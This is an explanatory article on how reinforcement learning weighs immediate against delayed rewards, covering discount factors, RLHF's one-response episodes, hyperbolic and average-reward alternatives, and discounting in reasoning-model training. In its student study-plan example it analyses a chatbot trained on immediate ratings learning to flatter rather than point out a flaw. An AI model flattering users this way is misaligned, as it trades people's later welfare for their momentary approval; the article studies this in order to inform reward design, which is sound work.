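# Balancing immediate rewards against long-term consequences in AI systems

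## How a learning system weighs the present against the future

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the action, and is adjusted so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers use it for chatbots and for recommender systems (the software that picks the next video, song or article for a user). In both cases the score usually comes from people, as a rating, a click or an hour of listening. People react to an answer within seconds, but its effects on them may take weeks to appear. The designer either chooses how much a consequence next month should count relative to a pleased reaction now, or leaves that choice to the defaults of the training code.

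### The discounted return

A *policy* is the rule by which the system acts: for each situation, it gives a probability to each available action. For a chatbot the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. The *reward* is the number the system receives for an action. Rewards arrive step by step, and the *return* is their sum, usually with later rewards counted for less. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which the sum runs, for instance one game of chess or one exchange with a user. Whatever happens after the episode ends adds nothing. If $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and the episode ends at step $T$, the return is

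$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. At γ = 1 every reward in the episode counts equally, while at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the training *myopic*. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, and the *optimisation horizon* is how many steps ahead an action's consequences count towards that return.

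Discounting keeps the total reward finite and makes training easier. Some interactions have no natural end, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, which makes the total useless for comparing policies. With γ below 1, the same rewards add up to 1/(1−γ), which is finite. Training is easier because discounting shortens the horizon. When a good result arrives after a thousand actions, the training procedure has to work out which of them contributed to it, and a longer horizon means more actions to consider. The exponential form above is standard, but there are alternatives, including average reward per step and hyperbolic discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) reports that hyperbolic discounting better fits the measured preferences of people and animals.

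### Reading a discount factor

A value such as 0.99 means little by itself, and practitioners translate it in two ways.

The *effective horizon* is the sum of the weights on all future rewards, 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, which means the discounted future carries the same total weight as 100 undiscounted steps. The *half-life* is the number of steps it takes a reward's weight to halve, ln 0.5 / ln γ, or about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) derives both for a system that discounts the past when sharing out resources fairly over time, and the same formulas apply to discounting the future.

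| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 30 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. The first $m$ steps hold a share $1-\gamma^m$ of the total weight, so at γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100 steps, the steps within it hold about 63% of the weight and later steps hold the remaining 37%. A long run of small rewards beyond the horizon can therefore matter, even though a single one hardly does.

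Both figures count steps, and the designer decides how long a step lasts. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026), on an engine controller, therefore starts with the physical time to be covered and calculates γ from it. A window of 100 time units with a decision every 10 units gives γ = 0.9. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman, Chan and colleagues, 2019) instead converts γ into time for OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, so a γ of 0.9993 gave a horizon of roughly three minutes of play. When a skilled version was trained further with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizon tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. Very small changes in γ can make a large difference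 in time, and OpenAI's own account of the project gives the half-life as 46 seconds at γ = 0.998 and five minutes at 0.9997.

The choice of time step is less obvious for a chatbot than for a game. If a step is one message, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about a hundred messages, which could take one user an afternoon and another half a year. If a step is a day, the same γ gives a horizon of a little over three months.

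### One response or a sequence

Many systems that learn from users avoid the issue by never adding rewards up over time. A *contextual bandit* observes a situation, picks an action and collects a reward, and it assumes that the action has no effect on later situations. It learns only which action earns the largest immediate reward in each situation. Full reinforcement learning allows an action to change the situations in which later actions take place.

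*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) contrasts two ways of recommending podcasts at Spotify. A bandit learns to maximise the immediate response to a recommendation, while a reinforcement learner optimises the whole series of interactions with a listener, since what the listener hears today affects how well next week's recommendations work. The paper reports that the podcasts a user is most likely to try once are often not the ones the user is most likely to keep listening to. A system that scores the first play may therefore recommend a different podcast from one that scores two months of listening.

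Bandit methods assume that an action affects only its own reward. Where this is true, taking the best immediate reward at each step also gives the best return, and a longer horizon would only add noise. The assumption becomes a problem when an answer changes the person who receives it or that person's circumstances.

Reinforcement learning systems do not necessarily give much weight to distant rewards. Maystre and his co-authors cite earlier recommenders that optimised sequences of recommendations, one per step, but used discount factors (γ) of 0.4 for news articles and 0.9 for products in a feed. Their effective horizons were about 1.7 and 10 recommendations. At γ = 0.4, a reward five recommendations away has a weight of 0.01, so the news system was close to a bandit in practice.

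### Where the counting stops in RLHF

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) details the procedure for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. The researchers began with a language model that had already learned to imitate answers written by people, then went through three stages.

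1. **Compared answers.** The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and a hired labeller ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Every pair within a ranking counts as one comparison, so nine ranked answers yield 36.
2. **A reward model.** The team trained a second model to predict those comparisons. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r(x,A)-r(x,B))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference.
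3. **The policy update.** The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty for drifting far from the starting model kept it from exploiting quirks in the reward model.

The third stage ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 different prompts. The reward model replaced the labellers, so no human took part.

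Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount (γ = 1) when they trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the method has a reputation for favouring what pleases at once. (Their training objective also contains a γ of 27.8, but that is the weight on ordinary text prediction.) Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that virtually all implementations use no discount, because the reward applies to the whole answer. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counted as a step and γ were 0.99, the reward at the end of a 500-token answer would reach the first token with a weight of less than 0.01, as if the opening hardly affected the answer's quality. Many implementations instead treat the whole answer as a single action, which leaves no delay for γ to act on.

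The short-sightedness comes from ending each episode after one response. InstructGPT's training environment presented a random prompt, scored the model's response, and then moved on to an unrelated prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes many RLHF methods as relying on this simplification, treating prompts as independent and alignment as a contextual bandit problem. The user's next message, what the user does with the advice, and how it turns out a month later therefore all have zero weight. Raising the discount factor γ cannot help, because there are no later rewards for it to multiply.

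Ratings can still reflect long-term consequences. A labeller who compares two pieces of advice may mark one down because it looks likely to end badly, and that guess then becomes part of the reward. It is hard to say how much foresight of this kind the ratings contain. In their evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues at first had labellers judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. The labellers also hadn't written the prompts, so any foresight came from someone other than the person asking.

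A system trained on a one-step objective can still produce behaviour that is coherent over many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can give far-sighted advice if raters like it. But this training does not correct the chatbot when advice that looked far-sighted turns out to be wrong.

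Lambert expects that discounting may matter again as models act as agents, taking many real steps, such as running code or browsing the web, before anyone scores the result. An episode then lasts as long as the task, but that alone doesn't account for what happens to the user afterward.

### A flattering answer and a candid one

Suppose a student shows a chatbot a study plan that skips half the exam syllabus. If the chatbot praises the plan, the student is pleased, and the chatbot receives a reward of 1 now and nothing later. If it points out the gap, the student is annoyed and the immediate reward is 0, but each of the next ten days of study goes better and adds a reward of 0.2. Without discounting, the candid answer is worth 2 and the flattering one 1. These numbers are invented, and how often a user's satisfaction conflicts with their later welfare is an empirical question.

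With one day per step, the return on the candid answer is

$$G_{\text{candid}} = 0.2\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{10}) = 0.2\,\gamma\,\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.8 the candid answer's discounted total is about 0.71, so flattery scores higher. At γ = 0.9 the total is about 1.17, and candour scores higher. The break-even is near 0.87, a half-life of about five days. Two settings that a designer might well consider close together therefore train the system towards opposite behaviours. A longer-lasting benefit would not change the result at γ = 0.8, because even 0.2 a day for ever has a discounted total of only 0.8.

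If the episode ends when the student rates the answer, the candid answer scores 0 and the flattering one scores 1, so the flattering answer scores higher for any discount factor γ, even γ = 1. To reverse the result, the designer has to extend the episode to include six days after the answer if γ = 1, or eight if γ = 0.9. Someone must also observe what happens on those days and score it.

Another way to reverse the result is to keep the episode at a single step but change the judge. If an experienced teacher rated the two answers instead of the student, and gave the candid one 1.5 because they expected the ten better days to follow, the candid answer would win immediately. This approach depends on the teacher's forecast being right.

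There are four views about which of these settings to change, if any. The first is that present approval is the right signal, because the person who asked can usually judge the answer. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want a different objective for life advice, but even they grant that present approval works well where success shows immediately, as with working code. The second view, held by Maystre and his colleagues at Spotify, is that systems should optimise measured long-run outcomes, which means extending the return over weeks or months of user behaviour. The third, the hindsight view, is that a person should still judge each answer, but only after seeing what came of it. The fourth, from Farquhar and colleagues, is to keep the optimiser short-sighted on purpose and let an overseer look ahead, by adding the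 overseer's estimate of an action's later usefulness to the immediate reward.

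## Choosing a discount in reward design

Whichever of the four views a designer adopts, the training code needs a discount factor, γ, and researchers disagree about what it represents. Some treat γ as a value judgment about how much next month matters compared with today, so changing it changes what the system is for. Others treat it as a training aid, like the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), which an engineer may set to whatever produces the best system. The difference matters because a lower γ makes training more stable. An engineer who lowers it for that reason is doing routine maintenance if γ is only a training aid, but is also deciding that a user's later life counts for less if γ is a value judgment.

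The economist Paul Samuelson proposed exponential discounting in 1937. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), it appealed because it is easy to work with. It follows neither from rationality nor from how people behave, and Samuelson himself stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) traces discounting in reinforcement learning to the mathematician Richard Bellman and calls it "a kind of mathematical hack".

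### What exponential and hyperbolic weights recommend

Suppose a person can have 100 now or 110 tomorrow and, as a separate choice, 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days. Exponential discounting multiplies an amount $t$ days away by $\gamma^t$. *Hyperbolic discounting* divides it by $1+kt$, where $k$ sets how steeply value falls at the start. With γ = 0.9 and k = 0.2 a day, the four payments have these present values:

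| Payment | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | Exponential, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 now | 100 | 100 |
| 110 tomorrow | 91.7 | 99 |
| 100 in 30 days | 14.3 | 4.24 |
| 110 in 31 days | 15.3 | 4.20 |

Hyperbolic weights favour the reward of 100 in the near pair and the reward of 110 in the distant pair. Many people choose the same way, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Exponential weights favour the 100 in both pairs, by 1% each time. At any γ above 0.909, they would favour the 110 in both.

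Under exponential discounting, an extra day of delay always multiplies value by 0.9, while under the hyperbolic curve it multiplies value by 0.83 today but by 0.97 a month from now. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) defines the exponential family as the one in which the relative weight of two dates a fixed distance apart does not depend on the time of evaluation.

A person who reapplies the hyperbolic formula each morning of the month at first plans to wait for the 110. When the 100 is five days away, both payments are worth exactly 50. After that, the person values the 100 more and takes it. A discount function is *time-consistent* if the plan that is best under it today is still best under it later. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend only on the length of the delay, only the exponential one is time-consistent.

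Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to discounts that change with the age of the system. A choice between two dated payments depends only on the ratio of their weights. If that ratio changes as time passes, the preference between some pair of payments will flip, so consistency requires every ratio to stay fixed. When weights depend only on delay, fixed ratios mean that each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, γ.

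Inconsistent discounting can leave a system with no reward at all. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, a system may collect a prize once, at any step, and the prize grows the longer it waits: 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, always below 1. Suppose the system weighs this step and the next equally and ignores the rest. The next prize is always larger, so the system always waits and never collects. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 collects at the third step, where the prize, discounted from the first step, peaks at about 0.61.

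The failing system has what Lattimore and Hutter call a constant horizon. Product teams build the same thing whenever they optimise "the next 60 days" and recompute the window at every decision. A window that closes on a fixed date is time-consistent, but someone has to know the date in advance, and the system ignores any rewards after it. How often rolling windows do serious damage is less clear. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth rarely show serious trouble, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. They also prove that a slight inconsistency in the discount, such as one caused by rounding errors, does little harm.

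### Why a hyperbolic system has to know the time

Uncertainty about risk gives designers a reasonable argument for hyperbolic weights. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* interprets γ as the probability that the episode survives each step. If a promised reward has a 10% chance of lapsing each day, a reward $t$ days away is worth $0.9^t$ of its face value. Exponential discounting therefore suits a risk that is constant and known. If the risk is constant but unknown, the designer must average the discount over the possible risks, and Sozou showed in 1998 that this average is exactly hyperbolic for a natural choice of prior.

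*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the formula for how the estimated risk falls the longer a promise holds. For k = 0.2, the expected rate of loss falls from about 1 in 5 a day at the start to 1 in 35 after thirty days without a lapse, because a promise that has held for a month is probably safe.

Someone who reasons this way does not abandon the plan. On day 30 the chance of surviving one more day is 7/7.2, so the 110 is worth 106.9, which still beats the 100. The reversal in the earlier example came from restarting the formula every morning, as though the person had learned nothing from surviving the month. Hyperbolic weights fixed at the outset are time-consistent, but the same offer calls for different responses on day 0 and day 30, so the policy must take into account elapsed time as well as the situation. An exponential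 discounter's policy does not need to track elapsed time.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* did not account for elapsed time. Its method treats a hyperbolic curve as a weighted average of many exponential ones. The system learns a separate estimate of future reward for each of several values of γ and combines them with fixed weights. Schultheis and colleagues object that the resulting policy is static. Moghimi and colleagues correct this by shifting the weights towards the larger values of γ as time passes. On 50 Atari games, the corrected version outscored the static one in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. It also scored considerably higher than a version that received the elapsed time but still optimised the inconsistent objective.

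Those are short training runs with three repetitions per game, and they compare two ways of pursuing a hyperbolic objective. They are evidence for handling time correctly, and they leave open whether anyone should choose hyperbolic weights to begin with. One practical obstacle is that the weights $1/(1+kt)$ add up to infinity. Schultheis and colleagues prove that a steady positive reward then has infinite value, so the designer needs either a finite episode or a steeper curve. (Whether a system ought to honour a user's own impatience is a question about whose judgement counts, and no curve answers it.)

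### Average reward

Another option is to drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step over an unending run. This treats all dates alike, but it also ranks the payments in the table equally, because a single payment of 100 or 110 adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows how far the indifference can go, using a prize much like the growing one above. A system that maximises its average reward over a fixed lifetime collects the prize on the last day. If the lifetime is extended without limit, the system never collects and earns nothing, although a reward close to 1 was always available.

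Hutter mainly asks when average and discounted reward agree. He rescales the discounted sum so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, then calculates it from later and later starting points. If this value and the long-run average both converge, their limits are equal. This holds for any sequence of bounded rewards and any discount whose weights decline and have a finite sum.

However, either the average or the discounted value may fail to settle. With rewards that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the average is 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted value alternates forever between 0.53 from a good step and 0.47 from a bad one. If the good and bad spells grow longer (one good step, two bad, three good, four bad), the average is still 1/2, but the discounted value swings almost from 0 to 1 because each spell eventually outlasts the horizon. Similarly, a recommender with a one-month horizon would evaluate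 a user's year by whichever month it was in.

If a system's horizon grows at least in proportion to its age, then the discounted value converges whenever the average reward does. The converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, which includes a fixed γ, whose horizon never grows. Hutter finds some appeal in the boundary case, where a system of age $k$ looks about $k$ steps ahead, and he remarks that people seem to plan in roughly this way.

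Average reward has a more serious drawback when people are affected, because it gives no weight to any period that ends. A bad year followed by an ordinary life does not change an average taken over an infinite future. The theory is also simplest in environments where every situation can recur, and Hutter points out that the real world is not like that, since someone who loses an arm does not get it back.

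### How patient is patient enough

A compromise would be to keep the discount but set γ so close to 1 that raising it further would not change any decision. Under the standard definition, given in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2023), a policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor at or above some threshold below 1.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both branches take equally long to return to the choice, the larger reward has the higher discounted value when $2\gamma^5 > 1$, or when the discount factor γ is above 0.87. A similar example in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a threshold of about 0.80.

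If the discount factor γ is below the threshold, the optimal policy can fail to ever finish the task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* describes a row of positions numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The five steps from 0 to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, walking to the goal costs 15 in total, while staying at 0 has infinite cost. With any γ below about 0.916, staying at 0 has the lower discounted cost, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

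Nobody knows the threshold beforehand, because it depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which is usually what the designer is trying to find out. For a chatbot that gives career advice, that delay may be years. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1, so choosing a very high γ isn't a safe solution.

### The case for γ as a preference

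Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what discounting a rational planner would use. He starts from seven axioms. Four are the usual ones of expected utility theory, which let a planner's preferences between gambles be written as numbers. Three more concern planning:

- Plans that lead to identical behaviour are equally good, even if they differ about situations that never arise.
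- The ranking of plans before an action matches the ranking just after it.
- A change to the plan matters less and less the further into the future it begins.

From these Pitis derives that the utility $U$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and following plan $\Pi$ afterwards, must have the form

$$U(s,a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big],$$

where $R$ is an immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what that might be. The multiplier $\Gamma$ plays the part of γ, but it may differ from one situation and action to another. It may even exceed 1 in places, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

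This supports the view that discounting is part of what the planner wants, though in a form that most people who hold that view would not recognise. The axioms do not single out one constant for all purposes. A person might reasonably want a chatbot to weigh the next few hours when helping them choose what to cook, and the next ten years when helping them decide whether to leave a job, and a single γ cannot express both preferences.

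Pitis also shows that a constant discount factor can misrepresent preferences that look harmless. A walker travels forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and may jump down a level but never climb back. The designer assigns utilities of 100 to the low path, 0 to the middle one and 50 to the high one, as well as utilities for routes that jump down partway. A model with γ = 0.9 that fits the best choices implies utilities of −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high one, which reverses their order. No other fixed γ below 1 corrects the fit.

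Pitis also shows that concern for the long run can be built into either the discount or the reward, which weakens the claim that γ alone carries the designer's values. For any fixed γ from 0 up to 1, the reward function $R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$ makes the right policy optimal, where $U^*$ is the utility of acting as well as possible from then on. At γ = 0, the reward has to contain all of the concern for the long run, and in the short-sighted approach the overseer has to put it there.

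Adjusting the reward to compensate for a low γ is exact only for the best policy. It can still reverse the ranking of imperfect policies, as with the cliff paths. Because training produces imperfect policies, a designer who relies on this adjustment should expect such errors in practice.

### The case for γ as a device

Naik and colleagues make a different argument against the preference view. It concerns *continuing tasks*, which never divide into episodes, such as managing a warehouse or, arguably, being a companion chatbot that talks with the same user for years. The textbook definition of the optimal policy in such a task is the one with the highest discounted return from every situation. A small problem always has such a policy, but in a large one the system cannot store a separate rule for every situation. It has to generalise, so improving its behaviour in one situation may worsen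 it in another. If one policy does better with new users and another does better with long-standing ones, the definition does not determine which policy is better.

Comparing policies overall requires deciding how much each situation counts. Naik and colleagues consider weighting situations by how often the policy itself encounters them. At a random moment in a long run, the expected reward at that step and at every later step is the long-run average $\bar r$. The expected discounted return is therefore $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, so the policy with the highest average reward ranks first at every discount factor γ. On this account, γ is a setting of the algorithm, and the real objective is average reward.

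As Naik and colleagues stress, though, common algorithms don't work that way. They pick the action that looks best from the current situation, so γ does change their behaviour, as in the choice between 1 now and 2 later. The argument therefore establishes what γ ought to be in a continuing task, but an engineer's choice of γ can still do harm. The argument also doesn't apply to chatbots trained on single responses, where each episode ends and the undiscounted sum of rewards is a good objective. Anyone who thinks average reward gives too little weight to a person's bad years will not want to adopt it just because the mathematics is cleaner.

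*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) makes a more practical argument by separating two discount factors that most code merges. The *evaluation* discount, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, is part of the problem and is used to measure how good a policy is. The *guidance* discount, $\gamma$, is what the system uses while planning. If the system knew exactly how its actions affect the world, the two should match, except where a lower $\gamma$ saves computation. When it has to estimate those effects from limited data, a lower $\gamma$, which shortens the planning horizon, can produce a policy that scores better under $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

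The reason is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to learn the accidents of its data. At γ = 0 only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the largest immediate reward everywhere. As γ rises, more policies become candidates. With 10 situations and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and near γ = 1 at least 256 of them could be optimal, depending on how the world works. The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one looks best by luck. Jiang and colleagues bound the resulting loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

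$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of observations of each action in each situation, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The left-hand term is the gap between the two effective horizons, which shrinks as γ rises. The right-hand term is the loss from misjudging the world, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ is therefore usually an intermediate value that rises as data accumulate.

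Their experiments support this. On 1,000 randomly generated problems with an evaluation discount of 0.99, Jiang and colleagues gave the planner between 5 and 50 records of ten steps each. The best guidance discount averaged between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. Those values correspond to effective horizons of about two or three steps, compared with a true horizon of a hundred.

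The direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size. In randomly generated problems, an action's effects soon fade, so a planner with a short horizon misses little. The effects of advice to a student or a patient may build up slowly, and a three-step horizon could miss most of what matters.

*Temporal-difference learning*, a common family of algorithms, keeps an estimate of future reward for each situation and corrects it against the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that lowering γ in these algorithms produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as keeping the original discount, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, and penalising large estimates, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. The weight of the penalty is $(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)/2\gamma$,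 so a drop from 0.99 to 0.9 amounts to a weight of 0.05. Statisticians call such a penalty *regularisation* and use it to keep a few lucky observations from producing wild estimates.

In tests on small grid worlds, a lower γ helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered all situations evenly, and when the system moved slowly between regions. Uneven data weaken the effect because the penalty barely affects rare situations. Data from real users are bound to be uneven, so a lower γ may help less there.

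The same tests weaken the case for shortening the horizon. A conventional penalty, with the discount left at 0.99, did about as well on the grid worlds, although the two methods' results differed on some larger problems. An engineer who wants stability can therefore often get it without reducing the weight on later rewards.

The two sides of the dispute are largely talking about different numbers. One is how much later consequences should count when someone judges the finished system. This is a value judgment that no training experiment can determine. The other is the γ the algorithm should use during training, which is an engineering question that can be settled by measurement. Teams can confuse the two when they have only one γ in their code and never write down the other.

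### Discounts in practice

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, is a clear example of using the discount factor γ as a training device. Its designers wanted it to win games and judged it by its win rate, but they changed the discount during training. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they explain that they tested longer horizons on an already trained system because they expected a skilled player, but not a beginner, to plan far ahead. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.999841, which corresponds to a horizon of 14 minutes.

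An average game lasted 40 minutes, or some 18,000 steps. At that discount, a win was weighted at about 6% of its full value at the start of the game. At the three-minute horizon the team had used earlier, the weight was about three millionths, so the system had to rely on nearer rewards such as kills and captured towers. It still beat most people, which shows that a short horizon can work when the intermediate rewards track the final goal. Dota 2 has many such rewards, but few exist for a user's long-term welfare.

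Language-model developers still mostly leave γ at 1, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes lower values as largely unexplored. A per-token discount would favour short answers, because it shrinks the final reward more when the response is longer. At γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer shrinks to 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and to 0.37 after 10,000. The longer answer is then worth attempting only if it is at least about two and a half times as likely to be correct.

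Interest in such discounts grew with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that these models may use many tokens on a question like "what is 2+3", and suggests a γ below 1 to make them trade effort against certainty. It also proposes training one model on a range of discounts, each tied to an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible", so that users could choose the discount through their instructions.

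Several experiments have tried lower values:

- **Shorter reasoning.** *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounting shortened answers to school mathematics problems by 22% for one model (Qwen2.5 7B) and 13% for another (Llama 3 8B), without a significant change in accuracy. The researchers tried several discounts and reported the one with the shortest answers among those that kept training accuracy up, so these are results for a well-tuned γ. Too strong a discount made the models less accurate.
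- **Fewer turns.** In *GEM* (2025), a language model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and heard after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. Lower values of γ pushed it towards halving the range each time, which needs about 5.6 guesses.
- **Separate discounts for separate rewards.** *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave a penalty for repetition a low γ, so that it fell on the offending words, and the reward for a correct answer a higher one. When the researchers lowered γ on correctness, the model began to drop lines of reasoning that did not quickly look promising.

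The last result is the most relevant to the dispute. While tuning a training parameter, the researchers produced a problem-solving system that favored immediate rewards over later ones.

Even with γ at 1, PPO, the algorithm behind many chatbots, has a second decay factor, λ, which controls how far back along a response it spreads credit for a surprisingly good or bad result. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 0.95 as a common value for λ, with γ at 1, and finds that any λ below 1 favours shorter responses when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. Setting λ to 1 instead adds noise that grows with the length of the response. *GEM* describes discounting across turns as incompatible with GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. It notes that developers who use GRPO cap the number of turns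 instead to control how quickly the model finishes.

### What the designer has to decide

The length of a step comes first, because the same γ can stand for a few seconds or for more than a year:

| One step lasts | Half-life at γ = 0.99 | γ needed for a half-life of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1/15 second | 4.6 seconds | 0.99999998 |
| 1 minute | 69 minutes | 0.999984 |
| 1 day | 69 days | 0.977 |
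| 1 week | 69 weeks | 0.851 |

A team that changes the length of a step must also convert the discount factor. If a new step lasts as long as $m$ old ones, the new factor is $\gamma^m$. Steps of fixed duration are safer than steps that follow the user's activity, because if each message is a step, the system discounts future rewards fastest for the heaviest users, whose lives it can affect most. Small errors in γ also matter. Pitis notes that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a steady stream of reward by more than 10%.

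Next comes the shape of the weighting, and every option gives something up.

| Objective | Choice between 100 and 110 a day later | Keeps to its plans? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The same at any distance: 100 at γ = 0.9, 110 above 0.909 | Yes | Effects far beyond the horizon hardly count, and nobody knows in advance how high γ must be |
| Hyperbolic, restarted at each decision | 100 when near, 110 when distant | No | Abandons its own plans |
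| Hyperbolic, measured from a fixed start | 100 at the start, 110 later on | Yes | The policy must track elapsed time, and the total may be infinite |
| Rolling window, equal weights | 110, if both dates fall inside the window | No | May postpone a benefit for ever |
| Fixed end date, equal weights | 110, if both fall before the end | Yes | Nothing after the end counts |
| Average reward | Indifferent | Yes | Ignores any period that ends, however bad |

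For a system that advises people, an exponential discount in calendar time is a sensible default. It is consistent, it needs no clock, and anyone can check what it implies. For example, a half-life of 30 days means that a harm a month away counts half as much as the same harm today. A manager, regulator or user can dispute that half-life much more easily than the equivalent daily discount factor, γ = 0.977.

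The training discount can be lower than the evaluation discount if that produces a better policy, as scored with the evaluation discount. Jiang and colleagues chose the training discount, γ, by cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest, and came close to the best fixed value at every amount of data they tried. They warn that a small test set can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is. If the evaluation discount has a half-life of 30 days, a team also has to follow users for 90 days to observe seven-eighths of the total weight, and a longer half-life lengthens the wait proportionally.

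## The view that present approval is the right signal

People who favour present approval see little need to follow users for months before judging a system. They would train on what users say and do at the time, and leave users to decide how an answer fits into the rest of their lives.

### Why the user's verdict might be enough

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, expressed this view in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to keep people's relationships with AI friends and therapists healthy. He answered that "people are smart. They know what's valuable in their lives." He added that when a designer thinks a use is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is right most of the time. He accepted that products occasionally do harm and that companies should design against it, but he opposed ruling out uses in advance. Patel largely agreed, though he doubted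 that people who use TikTok would say they are happy with the time they spend there. His example shows the difference between approval, which is a user's verdict on an answer, and engagement, which is only observed use, though companies often treat them as the same signal.

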